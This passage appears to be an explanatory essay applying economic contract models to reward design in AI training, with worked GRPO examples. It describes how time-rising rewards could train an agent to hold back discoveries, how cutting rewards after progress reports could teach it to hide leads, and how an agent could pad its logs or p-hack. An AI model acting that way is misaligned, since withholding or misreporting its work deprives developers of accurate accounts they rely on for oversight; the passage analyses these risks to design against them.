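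This guarantee holds whatever the engineer privately knows about the feature, but only if the engineer bears a full share of the losses or the test never makes mistakes. Suppose a feature has a 40% chance of being launched and earning 20, and a 10% chance of being launched and losing 60. Its expected value is 2, less than the total cost of 4, so nobody should test it. With a 25% share and no cap on losses, the engineer would lose 0.5 on average by running the test, and so wouldn't run it. If the company can't charge the engineer more than 5 for a harmful launch, the engineer gains 0.5 on average by running the test and the company loses 2.5.

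With a limit on losses, the best contract depends on how valuable the feature is in its ordinary case, which both sides know about. If that value is zero, as Liu and colleagues consider realistic for many companies, a launch bonus alone gives the best guarantee. Better features pass more often, so a modest bonus still favours them, and the company keeps more of the gains than it would by sharing them. If the ordinary case is valuable enough to justify the test on its own, a strict limit on losses rules out any positive guarantee. A looser limit may allow one, using either a share of the gains alone or a share combined with a bonus.

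These results cover contracts that combine a launch bonus with a share of value. If the company knows very little about the range of possible outcomes, no such contract with limited losses guarantees it any positive fraction of the surplus on every worthwhile test. A guarantee is possible again if it only has to cover tests with a large enough expected surplus. The model also allows only one test per idea. If engineers could keep testing a useless feature until it passed, as in p-hacking, the launch bonus would need further safeguards.

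### What carries over to AI training

Economists wrote these models about people and firms, so applying them to AI training is an inference. A language model in training doesn't bargain over a contract or plan a career. But on a long task, the developer also sets rewards for early success, late success and failure, and training reinforces behavior that earns high reward.

A reward that rises with time, like a rising bonus, can teach an agent to hold back a result. Suppose a schedule gives a reward of 4, 6 or 10 for a discovery reported in the first, second or third period. Four attempts at a task all make the same discovery in the first period, but three report it at once and one waits until the third. GRPO gives the attempt that waited an advantage of +1.73 and the other three −0.58 each, so training favours waiting. LexiHorizon's bonus for tool calls carries the same risk.

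Li's result suggests similar caution about progress reports. A developer might lower the reward for solving a task once the agent reports a promising lead, since the remaining work is easier. An agent trained this way could learn not to report its leads. It would be safer to fix the rewards before the task starts and use progress reports only to decide how long the agent may continue.

Tolerance of early failure is easier to provide. A reward that depends only on the final report isn't reduced by poor results along the way, much like the contract that paid only for the last ten periods. The developer can undo this by rewarding every intermediate score or stopping runs that start badly. However, the evidence that such rules discourage exploration comes from people, and was partly explained by their risk aversion. Training to maximise average reward doesn't create the same aversion.

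GRPO distorts the sizes of the contract's payments. In the first example, suppose that the developer gives 12 for a discovery and deducts 1 for each period of work. Working for up to three periods then earns 2.88 on average, while quitting at once earns nothing. In a rollout group where four attempts work and four quit, the workers' advantage is −1 on a bad project but averages only about +0.83 on a good one, because some of them still fail and dividing by σ shrinks their much larger gains. Half of the projects are good, so GRPO slightly favours quitting. Without the division, training would favour working, as intended.

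GRPO caps how much a single bad attempt can count, which resembles a limit on an engineer's losses. A developer could still borrow the idea of sharing long-run value by basing the reward for a discovery on the effect measured in fresh data. An effect that came only from p-hacking would average about zero there and earn no reward.

Developers have an advantage over most funders because they can read the agent's logs. If the logs reliably show real work, developers can use the contract for visible effort and reward a null result as much as a discovery. But proof of failure is a better basis for reward when the agent can pad its logs. In the impossible coding tasks, an agent could point to the test that contradicted the instructions, and a grader could confirm the contradiction without knowing how long the agent had searched. Most research questions offer no such proof, so graders have to judge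 a null result by evidence of the search itself.
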